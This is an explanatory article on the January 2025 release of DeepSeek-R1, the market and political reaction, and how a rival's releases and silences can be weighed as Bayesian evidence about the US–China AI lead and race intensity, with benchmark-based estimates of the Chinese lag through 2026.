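# What surprise AI releases by rivals, such as DeepSeek-R1, say about the AI race and its risks

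## What DeepSeek-R1 was and why it surprised people

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model, a program that learns from text to produce text. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025. It roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. The American company OpenAI had introduced a new type of AI with o1 four months earlier. DeepSeek charged about 4% of OpenAI's price and let anyone download the model for free. A week later, investors sold shares in Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips most such models run on, and it lost more market value in one day than any US company had before. Many politicians and commentators saw the release as news about a race between the United States and China.

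Whether the release was also news about safety depends on a chain of inferences. A surprisingly good model from a rival suggests that the *frontier lead*, the gap between the best models of each side, usually given in months, is shorter than people thought. A shorter lead may raise *race intensity*, how strongly each side speeds up in response to what it believes about the other. A more intense race may shrink the *safety margin*, the time and resources a developer can spend on safety without losing first place. A smaller safety margin may make a *catastrophe* more likely, meaning a disaster caused by AI on the scale of civilisation, including permanent loss of human control. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, connected several of these steps in an interview that Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek* quoted shortly after the release. He wanted the United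 States to stay ahead partly because otherwise "there's this racing dynamic", and hoped that restrictions on chip sales could "create a margin". Each step can fail separately, since a release can reveal a short lead without making anyone hurry, and companies can hurry without cutting their safety work.

### Reasoning models and OpenAI's o1

A *reasoning model* writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, while an ordinary language model starts its answer at once. In these steps, the model can test an approach, find a mistake and start again. Developers produce this behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of attempt that earned a reward more likely.

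OpenAI showed how much this could add when it announced o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared o1 with the company's earlier model GPT-4o on the 2024 AIME exams, which test mathematics among the strongest American high-school students. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. OpenAI also found that accuracy rose steadily both with more reinforcement learning during training and with more time spent reasoning before each answer.

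Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked and that more computing power would improve it, but not exactly how to reproduce it. OpenAI described its training only in general terms and showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

### DeepSeek, V3 and R1

DeepSeek is a research laboratory in Hangzhou. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that three computer scientists founded in 2016, according to IBM's *DeepSeek*. In December 2024, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. V3 uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text, which keeps it cheap to run. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3 as comparable to GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models that also answered without a long chain of thought.

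R1 is V3 with reasoning added. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described the method in detail. They began with an experimental version, R1-Zero. For each question they had the model write 16 answers, and a simple program checked whether each was correct and properly laid out. Training then favoured answers that scored above the average of their group of 16, in proportion to

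$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where *r* is the reward an answer earned. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and each right answer earns 1. The right ones then get a weight of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58, so a rare success on a hard question pushes the model harder than a routine one on an easy question. Nobody showed R1-Zero how a person would reason. Its score on the AIME nevertheless climbed from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its chains of thought grew longer without anyone rewarding length.

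R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, the team fine-tuned V3's base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on ordinary tasks such as writing. The table compares R1 with V3 and the December 2024 version of o1.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, % solved) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
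| MATH-500 (mathematics problems, % solved) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions, % correct) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |

DeepSeek ran the tests on its own models but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. R1 also matched o1 on fewer kinds of task than the headline comparison suggested. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, R1 answered 30.1% of questions correctly and o1 answered 47.0%. Guo and colleagues also acknowledged that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and was little better than V3 at software engineering. Reinforcement learning had improved R1 most on tasks where a program could check the answer.

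R1's release terms mattered as much as its scores. R1 is an *open-weight model*, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines, whereas o1 is available only through OpenAI's services. DeepSeek (2025) published R1 under the MIT License, which permits commercial use and modification, and expressly allowed others to train their own models on R1's outputs. A developer cannot recall a model released this way or see what people do with it. DeepSeek also offered R1 on its own servers and charged much less than OpenAI did for o1. VentureBeat reported prices of $0.55 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, compared with $15 and $60 for o1.

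### The $5.6 million figure

The training cost that many people remembered for R1, less than $6 million, was for V3. In its V3 report, DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Guo and colleagues put the additional cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, assuming the same rental price.

The V3 report states that the total covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial runs to test designs, methods and data. The total also excludes salaries, because it counts only chip-hours, and it uses a rental price for those rather than the cost of owning the machines. One analysis quoted in Transformer put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion.

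The figure is plausible as the cost of a single run, though. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas relating a model's size and training data to the computation required, and estimated about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model like V3, close to what DeepSeek reported. This suggests that the standard formulas held for DeepSeek's training too, but it does not explain how V3 performed so well for its cost. Much of the astonishment came from comparing the rental cost of one run with the many billions that American companies were investing in entire research programmes and data centres.

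DeepSeek's chips also drew attention because of *export controls*, the American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of a leading Nvidia chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the first of those rules, with slower connections between chips. In *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025), a collection of comments from fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, the computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum credited part of the result to low-level programming that worked around the chips' limited bandwidth. If a Chinese company could come this close to the frontier on restricted hardware, the controls seemed to be protecting the American lead less than their supporters had hoped. Others immediately disputed DeepSeek's account of its costs, its chips and its reliance on OpenAI's models.

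### The week after the release

DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, and the largest reaction came a week later. By 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on one ranking of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. DeepSeek's free app meanwhile passed ChatGPT to top Apple's American download chart, according to DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025).

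On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The loss of $589 billion in market value was more than twice the previous record of about $279 billion, according to the Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore. Meyer (2025) put the loss across the whole US market at over $1 trillion. Prices partly recovered later that week.

Investors feared that companies would buy fewer chips if good models needed fewer. This fear was separate from the belief that China had caught up. If DeepSeek had reached the same scores with ten times the hardware, the evidence that China had caught up would have been much the same, but Nvidia's shareholders would have had less reason to sell. In *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Yasir Atalan doubted that demand for chips would fall, because when a resource becomes cheaper to use, people often find so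 many new uses for it that total demand rises.

That evening Trump told House Republicans that the release "should be a wake-up call for our industries". He also said it could be "very much a positive development", because companies might get the same results for less money. The Hill's *Trump* reported this second remark, which most retellings omit. Days earlier Trump had announced a privately funded $500 billion AI infrastructure programme, and the administration seemed to Meyer as "blindsided" as the investors. The mood in China was national pride, though Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations noted that nobody there was declaring the competition over.

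Many commentators compared DeepSeek-R1's release to the Soviet Union's 1957 launch of Sputnik, the satellite that made Americans fear they had fallen behind. Atalan thought the comparison was poor because the Soviet Union had built Sputnik largely without American help, while DeepSeek relied on American chips and openly published research. Launching the first satellite was also a one-time achievement, whereas the lead in AI changes hands by small steps. Atalan still thought a later Chinese release might deserve the comparison if the US government did not respond.

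### Who was surprised

People who had followed DeepSeek closely had less reason to be surprised. The cost figure that alarmed investors on 27 January had been public since the V3 report in December. The same report mentioned R1 by name, because DeepSeek had used an R1-series model to improve V3's reasoning. DeepSeek had also put a preview, R1-lite-preview, on the web before the full release. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, described the preview as comparable to o1-preview, OpenAI's early version of o1, on several mathematics and problem-solving tests. It also reported DeepSeek's promise to release R1 openly.

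Some specialists did not think the step from V3 to R1 was large. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, called adding reasoning to V3 "relatively straightforward", because OpenAI had already shown that combining reinforcement learning with longer thinking worked. One commentator quoted in Transformer said DeepSeek fitted the existing curve of price against capability, and was cheap and good but not an outlier on either count. Atalan counted three other Chinese laboratories that claimed, at about the same time, to have matched o1.

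Michael Froman, the council's president, wrote that DeepSeek had stunned many researchers as well as investors. Even people who had read carefully about DeepSeek's earlier preview had something to learn in January. The preview had kept pace with OpenAI's o1-preview, but R1 matched the full o1, which was much stronger. By OpenAI's own figures, o1-preview solved 44.6% of AIME problems at the first attempt and the full o1 solved about 74%. The January release also came with the weights and a written method. But much of the information that moved share prices on 27 January was old and had only just reached a large new audience. A share price or a president's remark from that week shows how surprised that audience was, which is a poor guide to how much the frontier lead had changed.

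Later releases drew very different reactions. In November 2025 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K2 Thinking, which ranked second in the world on a widely used index of model capability. An article on Magzter observed that markets hardly moved. In January 2026 OpenAI warned that another "seismic shock" from China was possible, according to The Star's *OpenAI expects another ‘seismic shock’ from China*.

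The second shock came in July 2026 with Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter open-weight model that performed close to the newest systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (Liu, 2026) described renewed debate over whether China could match American models despite its limited access to chips. Within a day of the launch, *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) compared it with the DeepSeek shock of January 2025.

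## What a rival's release is evidence for

How much R1 should have changed estimates of the frontier lead depends on how much more or less likely such a release was if the lead was short than if it was long. If the release was equally likely either way, it was no evidence about the lead, however good the model. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the exact relationship.

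### Bayes' rule and conservation of expected evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives several equivalent forms of the rule. The easiest to use here works with odds, meaning one probability divided by another. For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

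The first fraction on the right is the odds before the evidence arrived. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

A high likelihood ratio alone does not make a hypothesis probable. The encyclopedia illustrates this with American deaths in 2000. People aged 75 or over were about ten times as common among those who died that year as among those who survived. But 0.9% of Americans died, so learning that a randomly chosen American was 75 or over raises the probability that they died to only 8.2%. Likewise, two people can agree on how strongly R1 pointed to a short lead and still disagree about how long the lead is, because they held different views before R1 came out.

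A second rule follows from the same mathematics. If someone will soon find out whether $E$ is true, then

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

A person's present belief must equal the average of their possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule *conservation of expected evidence* in an essay with that title. If someone expects to be more confident tomorrow, on average, they already have a reason to be more confident today. *AI Strategy Updates that You Should Make*, a forum post from the day Nvidia's shares fell, used the rule to advise that anyone who can foresee changing their mind in a certain direction should do it now.

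The rule limits only the average change in a belief, so a single outcome can still change it a lot. A likely small change in one direction can balance an unlikely large change in the other.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Late in 2024, an observer thinks the American lead over China could be 3, 9 or 18 months. For each case, the observer also estimates how likely a Chinese company would be to release something like R1 by the end of January 2025.

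| American lead | Probability beforehand | Chance of an R1-like release | Probability after a release | Probability after no release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 60% | 51% | 10% |
| 9 months | 50% | 20% | 43% | 52% |
| 18 months | 30% | 5% | 6% | 37% |
| Average lead | 10.5 months | | 6.5 months | 11.7 months |

The overall chance of a release is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 23.5%. The 3-month lead contributes 12 of those points, so its probability after a release is 12 / 23.5, about 51%. The odds form gives the same result for any pair of rows. Before the release, the odds of a 3-month lead against an 18-month lead were 2 to 3. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.05, or 12, so the odds after the release are 8 to 1.

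A release therefore lowers the observer's average estimate by 4 months, from 10.5 to 6.5, while the absence of one raises it by only 1.2 months, to 11.7. The absence of a release was more than three times as likely (76.5% against 23.5%), so the average of the two new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is still 10.5 months.

After the release, the observer still gives a 9-month lead a probability of 43%. Someone who started with these numbers and concluded in January that the lead had disappeared would have gone well beyond the evidence.

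### Surprise depends on the forecast

R1's release should hardly have changed the lead estimate of an observer who expected it. Some people had read DeepSeek's December report on V3 and tried the preview of R1. *DeepSeek v3*, a newsletter article written before R1 came out, already described V3 as plausibly as good as GPT-4o. Suppose that information had already brought such a reader to the 6.5-month estimate in the table, and that the reader gave the full R1 a 95% chance of following if the lead was 3 months, 90% if it was 9 and 80% if it was 18. The release would then lower the estimate from 6.5 to 6.3 months. A failure to deliver R1 would have been more informative, raising the estimate to 8.5 months.

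A release can also be surprising on one question but not on another. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that V3's low training cost was roughly what one should have expected. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and V3 came out roughly a year after the American models it resembled were developed. He also judged V3 to be less capable than those models, by an amount equivalent to about a factor of two in training cost. A cost eight times lower would therefore have been normal. But he thought it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to show the expected fall in costs. On this account, V3 is weak evidence about the economics of AI and stronger evidence about China's position.

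Amodei's argument depends on the fourfold rate, which he called a guess. He also cited a 2020 paper from his team that put the gain from better algorithms alone at about 1.68 times a year. At that rate, with the same factor of two, costs would have been expected to fall only about 3.4 times, and an eightfold fall would have been a surprise. Amodei had reasons to prefer the higher rate, since the older one left out hardware improvements and algorithmic progress had probably sped up. But he published the higher rate only after the event, so it is weak evidence that the fall was expected. He also leads a competitor of DeepSeek and was defending export controls that the release had put in doubt.

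### What silence should do

If a release shortens the estimated lead, a period without one must lengthen it. Suppose the true lead does not change and the three chances of a release in the table apply again in each later period of the same length. The observer's estimate is then 11.7 months after one period without a release, 12.6 after two, and 13.3 after three. Each quiet period adds less than the one before because it is the strongest evidence against a 3-month lead, and the probability of that lead has already fallen.

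These small changes are easy to overlook, because newspapers don't report when a Chinese company fails to match OpenAI in a given month. Someone who shortens their estimate of the lead by 4 months at every release, and leaves it unchanged between releases, will end up believing the lead is short even if it isn't.

Yudkowsky illustrated the mistake with a complaint from 1631 by Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Judges took a bad life as proof that an accused woman was guilty, but they also took a good life as proof, reasoning that witches pretend to be virtuous. Each trial showed only half of this reasoning, so the judges could seem to be responding to evidence.

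A strong Chinese release and a year without one can't both be evidence that China is closer to the United States than previously thought. A commentator might take the release to show that the American lead is nearly gone, and the silence to show that China is hiding its progress. Either inference could be right on its own. But anyone who would raise their estimate of China's strength after a silence must lower it after a release, because the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, have to average to zero.

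The rule also limits how much more alarmed a person can coherently expect to become. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% should therefore think there is at most a one-in-eight chance that their estimate will ever reach 40%. A person whose worry rises at release after release may still be reasoning correctly, because a run of surprises can happen, and small increases can be likely if there is also a small chance of good news that would bring a large decrease. Repeated large increases are harder to excuse, and suggest that the person's forecasts were wrong from the start or that the person is counting only the bad news.

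### Rivals choose what to release

A company may stay silent because it is keeping a good result to itself, though the example so far has treated silence as a sign that the rival had nothing good to show. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, studied what silence means when firms can hide their results. In their model, two firms work on a two-stage project without knowing whether the first stage is possible. A firm that solves the first stage can publish the solution, which earns a reward but lets the other firm start on the second stage too, or keep it secret and work on the second stage alone.

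Song and Zhao found that firms publish an early success, hide a later one, and give up if they have had no success by a certain date. A firm that succeeds late hides the result because its rival may soon give up. While both firms would still publish a success, a rival's silence means it has not had one, which lowers a firm's confidence in the project as much as the firm's own failure does. Once firms would hide a success, silence means only that the rival has not finished the second stage. Their equations imply that this silence carries almost no information at first, because a rival that had just succeeded would not have had time to finish that stage.

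The model concerns whether a technology is possible, and the question about R1 concerns who is ahead. In both cases, how much can be inferred from a rival's silence depends on the rival's habits, which can change. *AI Strategy Updates that You Should Make* predicted that Chinese companies would stop releasing their weights at about the time they caught up, since it makes no sense to give an opponent your best model in an arms race. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3, even though the model came close to the newest American systems.

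If the prediction comes true for other companies, both releases and silence will become less informative. Suppose a rival only 3 months behind would hide its best work, so that its chance of an R1-like release falls from 60% to 20% while the rest of the table stays the same. A release would then lower the average estimate only to 8.3 months instead of 6.5, and no release would raise it only to 10.9 months instead of 11.7.

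The leader also holds models back. *On DeepSeek's r1*, a newsletter article, rated R1 a notch below o1 and further behind o3, a stronger OpenAI model that the company had not yet released. DeepSeek may have had better models in its own laboratory too. Comparing release dates therefore gives the true lead only if both sides wait equally long before they publish. Otherwise,

$$\text{true lead} = \text{gap between releases} + \text{leader's delay} - \text{laggard's delay}$$

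R1 appeared about four months after OpenAI announced o1. If OpenAI had a model of that quality six months before the announcement, and DeepSeek had R1 one month before releasing it, OpenAI's true lead was nine months. These delays are hypothetical, and outsiders seldom know the real ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies publish information about the models they use only internally, including test results and computing resources, partly so that others can judge the pace of progress inside the company. Measurements based on public models, such as the next section's estimates of the Chinese lag, cannot by themselves correct for the delay before a model becomes public.

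### When speaking gives away progress

A company's decision to speak can be evidence, apart from what it announces. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this for safety warnings. Laboratory A knows whether its research is advanced, and when it tests its own AI system, it may find solid evidence of a dangerous capability. It can publish the finding, which lets others protect themselves, or stay silent. Laboratory B sees either a warning or nothing, then keeps to its research schedule or speeds up. The warning contains no performance figures, but it still gives B evidence about A's progress because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects.

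A warning from A gives B a reason to slow down, because it confirms a danger that makes rushing riskier. It also gives B a reason to hurry, because it hints that A is advanced, which makes catching up more valuable. If B hurries, A loses more when its own project is advanced, because it then has a valuable lead to protect. Advanced laboratories therefore stay silent more often than other laboratories with the same evidence of danger. B knows this, so it treats a warning as weaker evidence of A's progress, but it has no reason to doubt the danger.

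In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced. If an inspector published such findings at random, B would put the probability that A is advanced at 70%. When publishing is voluntary, 18.2% of the advanced laboratories with a finding publish it, compared with 28.3% of the others. The choice to publish therefore has a likelihood ratio of 18.2 divided by 28.3, or 0.64, which lowers the odds that A is advanced from 7:3 to 3:2, a probability of 60%.

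When a warning implies a 60% chance of an advanced project, B gains nothing on average from either hurrying or waiting, and the two laboratories' choices push the probability to this level. If B hurried after every warning, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that a warning would imply only a 44% chance, and hurrying would not be worth it. If B never hurried, advanced laboratories would publish as readily as the rest, a warning would again imply a 70% chance, and B would want to hurry. The stable outcome is that B hurries after about 61% of warnings. Ding's main theorem shows more generally that voluntary warnings sometimes make a rival speed up if, and only if, a finding published at random would have done so.

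The conservation rule applies to silence in the model. Before hearing anything, B puts the chance that A is advanced at 22%, counting projects with and without dangerous findings. A warning raises that to 60%, while silence lowers it just to about 20%, because only about 4% of projects lead to a warning and B already expected to hear nothing.

Ding's discount does not apply directly to R1. In Ding's model, a warning hides how good the system is, while anyone could download R1 and test it. DeepSeek's incentives may also have been the reverse of those in the model. A company that wants customers and recruits has more reason to publish when its work is going well, and Ding contrasts the model with research on company earnings, where firms with better long-term prospects have more reason to issue forecasts. If DeepSeek was that kind of company, publishing R1 was a further sign of strength, and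 its earlier silences suggested that it had little to show. An observer has to decide whether it was before putting numbers in the table's third column.

### Attention and overreaction

The amount of news about a release is a poor measure of how much evidence it provides, since much of what alarmed investors in January 2025 was not new. Amodei thought V3 was the real innovation and that people should have noticed it in December. He found R1 much less interesting as engineering, and suspected it attracted so much attention partly because it showed users its chain of thought, which is not evidence of who was ahead.

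To apply Bayes' rule to repeated news, a reader judges how likely each new item is given what they already know. Someone who has read DeepSeek's paper learns almost nothing about the lead from the hundredth article on it, because newspapers would have written that article whether the lead was 3 months or 18. The fall in Nvidia's shares is less clear evidence. A reader who cannot judge a technical paper might reasonably learn something from how thousands of investors reacted to it, but those investors were mainly pricing the future demand for chips, and Amodei called their reaction baffling.

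People also know that they can overreact to headlines, which complicates the conservation rule. In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed a closely related rule called Reflection, under which a person's current confidence in a claim should equal the confidence they expect to have later. Briggs (2009) showed in *Distorted Reflection* that this rule holds for people who are certain they will learn only true things and respond to them correctly. It fails in other cases, such as an example Briggs takes from David Christensen, in which a drug makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take the drug should not already believe they can fly.

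Briggs proposed a correction. If a person expects to hold a belief later with confidence *r*, their present confidence on that assumption should be

$$r - D_r$$

where $D_r$ is the amount by which they expect *r* to exceed what their evidence will support. Imagine someone who knows that a market panic would leave them 70% sure of a lead under six months when the evidence would justify only 55%. For this person, $D_r$ is 15 percentage points, and a foreseeable panic is no reason to raise their estimate today.

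Both of Briggs's conditions failed for many people in January 2025. Some responded too strongly to facts that had been public for weeks. Others believed the false claim that DeepSeek had built R1 for less than $6 million in total, which could worsen their estimates even if they applied Bayes' rule perfectly.

### Evidence of a close race and cause of a fiercer one

A release can also change the race, which is different from providing evidence about it. Learning that DeepSeek was close might lead American companies to hurry, and so might falling prices, political pressure or the use of DeepSeek's published methods. If everyone had already known the exact size of the frontier lead, R1 would have been no evidence about the lead, but it could still have raised race intensity by pushing down prices or alarming politicians.

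*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two firms that develop AI at a moderate pace and see each other's progress only after a delay. Each firm keeps to this pace as long as everything it has seen suggests that its rival is doing the same. If it detects faster progress, it switches to full speed. The progress it detects is both evidence of what its rival did some time ago and the cause of the race that follows. A firm that cheats builds up a lead during the delay, and the paper concludes that both firms can gain from a commitment to reveal internal progress before they deploy it.

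The causal effect of a release may seem to break the conservation rule, because a release can intensify the race but the absence of one doesn't make anyone slow down. Each release would then raise the expected danger, with nothing to offset it.

The rule still holds because a complete forecast already includes how people would react. In the worked example, the chance of a release is 23.5%. Suppose the chance of an intense race is 60% if a release comes and 30% if it does not. The forecast before the event should then be 0.235 × 60% + 0.765 × 30%, or about 37%. A release raises it to 60%, and no release lowers it to 30%. The calculation is the same whether the 60% is high because the release reveals a short lead or because it frightens people into hurrying. If no release comes, the forecast should fall even though nobody has slowed down, because a possible cause of an intense race has not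 appeared.

Someone who forecast 30% before R1 came out, by imagining only a world without a release, had made a mistake. Part of their later jump to 60% corrects that mistake and has little to do with what R1 showed. The same applies to estimates of the risk of catastrophe. A person who already expected Chinese companies to catch up at some point, and American companies to hurry in response, had already included much of the danger from R1 in their estimate.

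The distinction matters more to someone deciding what to do. If a release is only evidence of a short lead, preventing it would leave the lead just as short, and fewer people would know. If it is a cause of danger, preventing or delaying it might reduce that danger. A rival's reactions can also change while its beliefs stay the same. In Ding's model, a larger reward for publishing warnings makes the rival speed up after a larger share of them, but over a wide range of rewards, the probability it assigns to the other laboratory being advanced stays at 60%. An analyst who tracked only what each warning revealed about progress would miss the change in behaviour.

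Ding recommends comparing the date of a rival's response with the rival's existing plans, and separating faster research from purely defensive steps. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious weaknesses in widely used software. Soon afterwards, OpenAI expanded its own programme of restricted access for cybersecurity, which it had been running since February. Ding concluded that it was impossible to tell from public records whether the disclosure had changed OpenAI's release schedule. There is clearer evidence of a reaction in another case, where OpenAI reported that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Dates can also rule out a cause. The $500 billion infrastructure programme cannot have been a response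 to the fall in Nvidia's shares, because Trump announced it days earlier.

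## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that American companies built every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025. During that time, the Chinese lag ranged from four to 14 months. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 each shortened the lag for a while. Estimates for a single model can differ by six months, though, because analysts choose different tests and count from different dates.

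### From test scores to months

In April 2026, DeepSeek released V4 Pro one day after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, compared the two. CAISI (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 solved 100% of the problems on one mathematics test and V4 Pro solved 97%. On PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro scored 44%. Overall, CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

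The gap in mathematics looks small partly because no model can score above 100%. To combine easy and hard tests, CAISI used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. Each model *i* has a capability $\theta_i$, each task *j* has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

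CAISI estimated the models' capabilities and the tasks' difficulties by choosing the values that best fitted all the results together. On its capability scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task should be about $3^{460/200}$, or 12.5, times as high. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time, a difference of 43 percentage points. If V4 solves a task 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.8% of the time, a difference of less than three points.

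To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for an older American model that performed about as well as V4. The closest was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. So "3%" and "eight months" can both correctly describe the gap between V4 and GPT-5.5.

Percentage differences in a combined score are even harder to interpret. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one number, on a scale that gives GPT-5 a score of 150. V4 scores 149.2 and GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, so V4 is about 6% lower. That percentage depends on the scale's zero point, which is arbitrary. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, V4 would be 16% lower, though the gap in points would be the same. The gap in months would not change either. Epoch found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so V4's deficit equals about eight months of progress.

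Two well-known estimates give the American lead as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in March 2026, and Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, put it at 6% in June and lower by October. The two organisations measured the lead separately, so these figures do not show that it doubled in the spring. Converting either percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores rise on the scale behind it.

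### Which date to count from

A lag in months is easier to understand than a gap in points, but analysts still have to decide when American models reached the Chinese model's score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) described the options. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. Counting from the first American model that scored higher gives a low estimate of the lag, and counting from the last record-setting American model that scored lower gives a high one. Analysts can also draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure the time between the lines. A trend line depends less on any single release, but it is slow to show a real change.

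R1 scored 139.7 on Epoch's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024, and the full o1, which Epoch dates to 17 December. R1 was therefore 1.1 to 4.3 months behind when DeepSeek released it. Epoch's trend line for the frontier reached R1's score in mid-November, which gives a lag of about 2.2 months. The smallest gap in Epoch's earlier study was four months, which is closer to the high estimate.

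All of these estimates measure how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now. scaling01 distinguished this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, the time the laggard will need to reach the leader's present level. The forward-looking gap is longer if the leader is speeding up or the laggard is slowing down. It is also more relevant to a company deciding how much time it can spend on safety, but estimating it requires a forecast.

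### Estimates from R1 to DeepSeek V4

In his January 2025 essay on export controls, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, performed close to the level of American models 7 to 10 months older. Based on release dates in Epoch's index, V3's lag was shorter, at about 3.5 to 6 months. The estimates probably differ partly because Amodei considered when companies had trained their models, which outsiders seldom know.

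CAISI published the first of its own comparisons in September 2025. It tested R1, an updated R1 and the newer DeepSeek V3.1 against four American models on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model beat the DeepSeek models on almost every benchmark. Its lead was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where it solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models.

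Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. The table compares some of its results with those of R1 and GPT-5.

| Test (% solved) | R1, January 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| GPQA (PhD-level science) | 72.6 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
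| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 58.3 | 84.3 | 91.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 25.4 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 16.7 | 40.0 | 73.5 |

The original R1 scored only 2.3 points below a model seven months newer on academic knowledge, but 57 points below it on hacking challenges. Kimi K2 Thinking nearly matched GPT-5 in science and knowledge and beat it on another mathematics test. But it scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, then more than five months old, on software engineering and both cybersecurity tests. Together, these results are less impressive than Kimi's second place on a popular index, which drew little reaction from markets.

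The cost comparison had also shifted in DeepSeek's favor by the time of V4. In September 2025, CAISI found that an American model matched V3.1's performance for 35% less on average. In May 2026, it found that V4 cost less than the most competitive American alternative, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. DeepSeek could therefore put pressure on American prices even while eight months behind in capability.

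Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, a figure that also circulated that spring. Most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese, but this is not a direct measure of the gap between Chinese and American models, because it leaves out Chinese models offered only as a service, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and includes American ones that anyone can download, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

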